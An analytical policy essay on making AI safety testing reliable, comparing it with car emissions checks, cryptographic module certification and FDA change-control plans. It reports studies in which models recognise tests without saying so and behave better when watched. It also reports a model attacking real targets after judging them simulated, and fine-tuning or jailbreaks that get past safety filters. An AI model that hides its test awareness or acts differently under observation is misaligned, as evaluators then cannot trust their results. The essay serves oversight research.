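The European Union was already preparing a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, and nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group working on the new rules. New types of car have had to pass a test on public roads before approval since September 2017, and all new cars have had to since September 2019. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU has since reduced that allowance in stages.

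A second reform, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, has applied since September 2020 and deals with cars already on the market. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million registrations must test at least 70, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover emissions. The minimum prevents a government from protecting its own car industry by neglecting the checks, though the government could still choose cars it expects to pass.

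The regulation also addresses lenient approval. A carmaker can seek approval in any member state and then sell the car throughout the EU, much as an AI provider can pick its notified body. The European Commission now assesses the national approval authorities and can test cars itself. It can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, or €3 billion for 100,000 cars, if no member state has already punished the same violation. The largest fine for a first violation of the Illinois AI law, by contrast, is $1 million.

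Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the road test than from earlier models that had to meet the same laboratory limit. This is good evidence because cars can't detect the sensors in advance. The improvement began with models approved from 2017, before the market checks and fines applied, so the road test was probably the main cause, though publicity and lawsuits may also have helped.

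Carmakers know when the road test will happen and what range of temperatures and driving styles it allows, so they could still tune a car to be clean only within that range. Roadside sensors and checks on cars bought from ordinary owners are harder to prepare for.

### When an AI model recognises a test

Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes a great deal of text about AI testing and many graded exercises. Simulated tests also contain clues. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that a popular automated testing program could give the model suspiciously convenient tools or invent obviously fake results.

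They built a more realistic simulation and had it reproduce tasks from records of their AISI colleagues using Claude as a coding assistant. They then paired each real record with its simulated version and asked several models which one came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the simulated task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could again tell the test from ordinary use, so the task itself can reveal a test even when the setting is convincing.

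#### How often models notice

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With written reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. Opus's lower rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since that model was slightly better at recognising the tests when asked.

Later models can recognize a test without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. A tester who only searched the transcripts for the word "test" would have wrongly concluded that models were recognizing tests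 less often.

Developers report the same trend. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness inside the model and used another AI model to judge whether the awareness had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it apparently had in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. AISI's own tests used a looser measure, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its intended goals.

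Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to American companies.

#### Does it make them behave better?

cheema objects that Anthropic's 43 percent gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This is a fair complaint, because a model that suspects a test might become more careful, less careful or no different.

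In one experiment, an AI model behaved better when told it was being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less during emissions tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes similar results from Apollo Research, where removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

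OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

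These findings can be reconciled if an agent's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test measures. For example, an agent that meets a warning halfway through a job may ignore it if it believes the test measures persistence, but will stop if it believes the test measures caution. peralice's added line mentioned behaviour, which may have been enough of a hint. Testers can't correct for awareness by marking every score down a little, because the error could go either way.

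#### What a test result is still worth

Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence. AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during its July 2026 cyber test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real.

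Good behaviour is harder to interpret, particularly if the test is meant to show what an agent does when it thinks nobody is watching. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports disagreement over whether scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

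Tests of safeguards against misuse are probably less distorted when the model suspects it is being tested. A real attacker who wants a nerve agent sends much the same request as a tester, so the request doesn't reveal the test as the sabotage tasks did. If AISI gets past the weapons filter with a jailbreak, the jailbreak works whether or not the model suspects a test. The main worry is a pass, because the model may have refused only because it suspected a test. The tester can remove many of the remaining clues by behaving like a customer.

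### Testing through ordinary accounts

A tester can test a chatbot unannounced by opening accounts under ordinary names, paying the normal price and using the same app as everyone else. To test the weapons filter, it might spread its 300 requests across 30 accounts over a month, mixing them with questions about recipes and homework. It would include typos in some requests, and record the date, the product and the model shown on the screen.

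Unannounced tests measure an AI product in normal use, as roadside sensors do with car emissions. They prevent a developer from giving the tester a stricter filter than customers get, or from assigning its best staff to watch the tester's account. They also remove clues that the model might use to recognize a test, such as an artificial set of instructions or a long series of similar questions.

Account monitoring would complicate unannounced testing. If the developer closes each account after three forbidden requests, the tester needs 100 accounts to send 300. The tester should count those closures as a success for the safeguards, because a real attacker would face them too. The developer might also link the accounts through payment details or similar wording and realise it is being tested. It may report the tester to the police, and good-faith researchers already risk losing their accounts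 under many companies' terms. A law or a regulator's written authority could protect testers and researchers, and ideally nobody would tell the developer about the test until it is over.

Ordinary accounts also give testers only black-box access, which makes new weaknesses slow to find. A good programme would use deep, announced tests to find them and unannounced tests to check that customers get the protection the developer promised.

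#### Models without customers

Nobody can open an ordinary account for an unreleased model, so the tester still needs the developer's consent and can't test it unannounced. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release, it relied on Anthropic for access and some information, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

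Some released models are also closed to ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards on biology and hacking. A tester with an ordinary account therefore can't learn how the looser version behaves. A regulator could arrange for an existing trusted customer to run the test, though the customer might fear losing its access.

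For models that go on general sale, a tester could repeat part of its pre-release test through ordinary accounts a few weeks after launch. Suppose the weapons filter let through 1 request in 300 when the developer knew about the test, and 15 in 300 in the repeat test. As with the Volkswagens, the gap wouldn't prove cheating, since the developer might have loosened the filter to reduce complaints, but it would give a regulator a specific question to ask. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track a similar gap inside OpenAI, where researchers can see real use, but outsiders would need ordinary accounts to do this.

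Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the responses from a developer's interface. Testers could do some of this cheaply by sending a small set of questions from a few dozen accounts every day.

### The election test: which Claude?

Even when testers use a public product, they can examine something different from what most people receive. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

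Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the developer interface, which software companies use to build Claude into their products. A company's own chat app may add instructions, web searches or links to official information that the bare model lacks. If a user asks about a polling place, for example, a web search could find the current address where the model alone might give an old one.

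The non-profit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards don't explain much of Claude's error rate. But a small sample could miss a real difference between the two routes. A tester would need roughly 470 questions on each to distinguish reliably between error rates of 33 and 25 percent.

Testers should still test the developer interface, because people also use Claude through other companies' products, which may not add the safeguards in Anthropic's app. They should ask the same questions through the app and the developer interface and publish the results separately, so that a voter using the app and a company building a voting guide can each find the figure that applies to them.

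Developers' own tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the product may be safer than the result suggests. The card also reports that the model's election results were within the margin of error of its predecessor's, but a voter can't learn from that comparison how often either model is wrong.

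### Does any AI law provide for unannounced tests?

European law comes closest to providing for unannounced tests of AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which sets the EU's general rules on product safety checks, lets national authorities inspect without notice and obtain products under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them use both powers remotely, so an official could open an account under another name and test a hiring system without warning its provider.

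But the Act doesn't require anyone to do this, and unlike the rules for cars, it sets no minimum number of tests. Its high-risk rules also don't apply yet. Under the Code of Practice for the most capable models, developers appoint their own evaluators, so they know about each test.

Neither Illinois nor California requires unannounced tests of AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order an extra assessment at any time. The order could surprise the developer, but the licensed assessor would then work with the developer's staff and systems. The White House accord leaves the arrangements to the companies and their auditors. Brundage and colleagues reserve surprise inspections for their highest level of assurance.

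Surprise inspections inside a company may well be difficult, but testers can already run unannounced tests through ordinary accounts. A law could require a public body to run a minimum number of these tests each year on every widely used chatbot and publish the results. It could also protect the testers from account bans and lawsuits. Testing could start before there is an agreed pass mark, because a large gap between announced and unannounced results would be worth investigating under any standard.

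## Retesting after updates: cryptographic modules and medical AI

An unannounced test shows how well a safeguard works that day, but the developer may change the system a week later. Encryption products and medical software also change after testing. In the United States, an encryption product is approved as one exact version and must go back to a laboratory after most changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets makers of medical AI agree with it in advance on some changes, which they can then make without applying again.

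### Approval for one exact version

A cryptographic module is the chip or software in a product that encrypts data and creates keys. US federal agencies must use modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with Canada's cybersecurity agency. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against a federal standard, FIPS 140-3. Government reviewers check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

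The certificate lists the version and the operating environments that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, in its May 2025 version, has twelve kinds of submission, most of them for changes to a module that already has a certificate. These are the most relevant to AI:

| Change | What the laboratory does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New contact details or corrected grammar | No tests | Same certificate |
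| Code changes that don't affect security | Confirms this and tests the affected requirements | Same certificate and expiry date |
| New operating environment | Repeats a full set of standard tests | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Fix for a publicly listed vulnerability | Tests the affected requirements and repeats some standard tests | Same certificate and expiry date, usually without the flawed version |
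| Security changes of less than 30 percent | Tests the affected requirements and repeats the full set | New certificate and expiry date |
| Larger security changes | Tests the module as if it were new | New certificate and expiry date |

NIST applies the 30 percent limit separately to a module's algorithms, keys and other security parameters, services, self-tests and security states. If a maker changes two of ten security services, that counts as a 20 percent change.

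This percentage is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of danger. One bad line in the code that creates keys could make every key guessable. Similarly, an AI developer could ruin a weapons filter by changing a single number, the threshold at which it blocks a request. The rule works tolerably for encryption because even a small security change has to go through a laboratory. An AI law that copied the percentage and exempted everything below it would miss some of the worst changes.

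The laboratory must also confirm that the maker has described the change correctly and has altered nothing else, even by accident. NIST can reject the classification and require a full submission. Under the Illinois law and the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the developer is usually the first to judge whether its own change is substantial.

A full certificate lasts five years. After that, NIST moves the module to a "historical" list, and each agency decides whether to accept the risk of using it. A module can also become historical early if NIST stops approving an algorithm it uses, even if the module hasn't changed. NIST can revoke a certificate if someone finds a serious flaw or if the maker supplied false information. AI certificates could also distinguish between historical and revoked, since an old certificate should carry a different warning from one for a filter that anyone can now bypass.

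### A year in the queue

Makers of cryptographic software release new versions every few weeks or months. But testing and validation recently took up to two years, according to *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes the delays to staff shortages, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents.

CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the 30 most recent validations took 348 days on average. An AI developer that updated its system 24 times a year would make about 23 updates in that time, so the certificate would describe a version that few people still used.

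Much of the delay can be time spent waiting for a review to begin. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module from sec-certs, a project that tracks NIST's public list, shows at least 377 days from listing to the final stage. The module waited 329 of those days for its review to begin, and the review, including the laboratory's replies, took the other 48. An Intel module tracked by sec-certs spent 250 of its 341 days waiting.

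NIST officials put the backlog at about six months in early 2026, down from nearly two years in 2020. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules, but only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had been waiting for about a month or less, and the other four since 2025. Roughly 50 modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer reviewers' comments, so hiring more government reviewers would remove only part of the delay.

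NIST achieved this while its laboratory responsible for the programme lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289. One reform that helped was the introduction of interim certificates, for which NIST does less review itself and relies more on the accredited laboratory. These certificates are valid for only two years, which limits how long a mistake can last, but the reduced review makes a lenient laboratory less likely to be caught.

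A second reform automates part of the paperwork. Laboratories submit evidence in a standard machine-readable format, and software immediately flags missing or inconsistent items. A person still checks whether the submission makes sense, for example that a network switch isn't classified as a software module. NIST is introducing these tools in 2026 and eventually wants validation to take days. However, the project concentrated on first submissions and left vulnerability fixes, where delay does the most harm, for a later phase.

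NIST is also working towards letting makers test their own products. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an earlier status report (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025), describes how an organisation could gain accreditation, test its own modules and report the results directly to NIST. This would save time, but the tests would no longer come from a third party. Self-testing might be acceptable for encryption algorithms, because a computer can compare the module's output with the right answer, but it would be much riskier for a weapons filter, where the result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries.

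### When a fix costs the certificate

Approval tied to an exact version can discourage makers from fixing security flaws. Suppose a maker fixes a flaw in a certified module the day after someone discovers it. The fixed version has no certificate yet, but the flawed version may still have one, so a cloud company that serves federal agencies has to choose between the safer module and the certified one.

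FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has acknowledged this conflict. In its policy on cryptographic modules, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a repaired module without a certificate to a certified one with a known flaw. It tells cloud companies to install a repair promptly if they can, and to keep proof that updated major versions are submitted to NIST's programme within six months of release. FedRAMP also warns against creating pressure to rely on software with known flaws, though the policy doesn't measure how often this has happened.

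FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach in rules that the programme is phasing in. The rules treat later versions of a certified module much like the certified version, except for new algorithms, which no laboratory has checked. This limit is sensible because it stops makers from adding untested functions under an old certificate while still leaving room for repairs.

NIST has also tried to make repairs easier. Under the previous version of the standard, it waived its fee for fixing listed vulnerabilities and handled these cases as quickly as minor changes, according to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), a guide by the testing laboratory atsec. When deciding whether to revoke a certificate, NIST also considers whether the maker reported the problem itself.

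Fixes can come very late in other certification schemes. *sec-certs* (2023) examined 25 updates to products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for product security. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several others declared known flaws outside the certificate's scope and left the reasons in a confidential report. These cases show that a product with a valid certificate can still have flaws that any attacker could look up, though they don't prove that certification caused the delays.

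A year's wait would be much too long for AI safeguards, since OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But a quick fix may not work, and outside testers may not get to check it. AISI, for instance, never got to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A good rule would let the developer release an urgent fix immediately. The certificate would then be marked "fix awaiting test" and be withdrawn if no outsider had tested the fix within, say, two weeks.

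### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again if a software change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Makers of AI devices often want to retrain the AI as they collect more data, so the FDA lets them include a predetermined change control plan in an application. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each.

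The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a first final version from December 2024. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it applies to all three of the main routes by which devices reach the market. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the guidance, which recommends that a plan contain:

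- a description of each planned change
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing the changes
- an assessment of their impact

For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on new scans from the same kinds of scanner. The maker would test each new version on 2,000 scans kept out of training, and release it only if it found at least as many strokes as the old version and raised no more false alarms. The impact assessment might cover the risk that the software improves on average but gets worse for older patients.

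The ordinary rule still applies to changes that the plan doesn't describe. For example, if the maker wants to support a type of scanner that isn't in the plan, it may need to submit a new application. The same is true if it makes a planned change but skips the agreed tests. A plan also can't give a device a new intended use, so this maker couldn't use it to turn the stroke software into a tumour detector.

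For the weapons filter, a developer and a tester could agree in advance that the developer may retrain the filter or adjust its threshold. Each new version would have to block at least 99 percent of a fresh set of forbidden requests and no more than 5 percent of ordinary chemistry questions. Putting a new model behind the filter, or giving the chatbot a new tool, would still require a full outside test.

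This would be much faster than sending every change to a laboratory, but under the FDA's system the maker runs the agreed tests itself. An AI plan would be more credible if an outsider kept the test requests and ran them. It would also be less reliable than a medical plan because, unlike patients having brain scans, people who want weapons try to fool the software and can invent attacks that nobody thought of when the plan was written.

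### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when its assumptions fail. This would cover the discovery of a universal jailbreak, provided the auditor lists "no known universal jailbreak" among the assumptions, along with the model, the threshold and access through the public app.

Brundage and colleagues want checks at three speeds, depending on how quickly things change:

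- Once or twice a year, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture.
- Events such as a new model, further training or a serious incident would trigger their own reviews.
- Automatic monitoring would run all the time, to catch changes in settings or in the system's answers.

Companies would tell auditors about changes before making them. After an important change, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have versions of this system.

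Deciding which changes are important is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this for AI. If every small adjustment cancelled a certificate, developers would spend most of the year without one and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. A strict rule about jailbreaks would have a similar effect, because AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing. A more workable assumption might be that no known jailbreak gets past the filter for longer than a week.

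### Updates that weakened safeguards

An update meant to improve a product can weaken a safeguard. OpenAI described one case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was much more inclined to flatter users, and it also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' ratings, and believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

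The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A retest that only repeated the same tests would not have helped.

Customers can also weaken a safeguard by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on their own data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on common, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less.

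GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, and newer ones may be less affected. But the experiment suggests that a model's certificate shouldn't automatically cover versions that customers have fine-tuned, even if the training data looks harmless.

### How often to retest

These cases show that updates can weaken safeguards, but not how often they do. If a developer released 24 updates a year and each had a 5 percent chance of weakening a safeguard, it would average 1.2 failures a year and have a 71 percent chance of at least one.

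If a test always detects a failure, the average delay before detection depends only on when the tests take place. A failure that begins at a random moment goes undetected for an average of six months with yearly tests and half a month with monthly ones. If yearly tests were the only way of noticing problems, at least one safeguard would be weakened for about five months of an average year.

If tests come at completely random times that average one a month, the average delay is a full month, twice as long as with regular monthly tests. The gaps between random tests vary in length, and a failure is more likely to begin during a long gap than a short one.

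Randomness may still be worth the extra half month because a developer can't prepare for the date. Suppose a company loosens its filter for 20 days of every month to please customers, then tightens it in time for a regular test on the 30th. Regular tests would never catch this. Random testing has about a 49 percent chance of catching it within one month and an 86 percent chance within three. Unannounced tests have the same advantage only if the developer can't guess the date from a regular pattern.

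One compromise is to test once in each calendar month on a randomly chosen day. The average delay is about 0.58 months, only slightly longer than with fixed dates. But if the test comes on the 3rd and the developer notices it, the developer knows there won't be another test that month. A few extra tests at completely random times would reduce that problem.

#### When tests miss failures

Tests don't catch everything. Let *p* be the chance that one test detects a failure, and *T* the average time between tests. On average, it takes 1/*p* tests to find the failure. With regular tests, the average wait is *T*/2 for the first test and *T* for each later one, so the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). With random tests, the average wait is *T* for every test, including the first, so the average delay is *T*/*p*.

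| Chance that a test detects the failure | Yearly tests | Regular monthly tests | Random tests averaging one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 18 months | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 54 months | 4.5 months | 5 months |

Random timing always adds half of *T* to the delay, so its relative effect is smaller when tests catch fewer failures. If a test catches only a fifth of failures, random timing makes the delay 11 percent longer than it is with regular monthly tests.

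Testing each update on release also finds failures sooner. Suppose updates come every half month and a test catches half of all failures. If the tester checks each update on release, the average delay before a failure is caught is half a month. With the same number of regular tests scheduled without regard to release dates, it is three quarters of a month. But release tests alone would miss a jailbreak that someone discovers between updates, so a good programme also needs scheduled or random tests.

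The formulas also assume that every test has a fresh chance of finding the failure. If the filter fails only in Portuguese and all the test requests are in English, *p* is zero, and testing every day won't help. Testers should therefore change their methods from one round to the next. Frequent tests would have to be mostly automated, since AISI's full expert attacks can take several weeks. Experts could attack the system once or twice a year and after major changes, and add what they find to the automated tests.

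### What 300 clean results prove

A weapons filter with a true failure rate of 1 percent would block all 300 forbidden requests in a test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If a filter blocks all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent.

The test is less likely to detect smaller problems. If an update raises the failure rate to only 0.2 percent, a test of 300 requests has a 45 percent chance of revealing at least one failure.

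These figures hold only if the 300 requests are independent draws from the kind of request the tester cares about, and often they aren't. If a tester writes 20 requests and makes 15 slightly reworded copies of each, the filter may treat all the copies alike. If it does, the test contains only about 20 independent attempts, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is probably below 14 percent.

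Determined attackers violate the assumption even more. They don't choose requests at random, and they learn from each refusal what to try next. Once they find a universal jailbreak, nearly every later request may succeed, so a filter that blocks 99.9 percent of ordinary forbidden requests could block almost none of theirs. Attackers can also keep trying. Even if each attempt were independent and had only a 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

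A test report should give the failure rate for ordinary requests separately from the results of expert attacks, and state whether the experts could adapt their attacks during the test.
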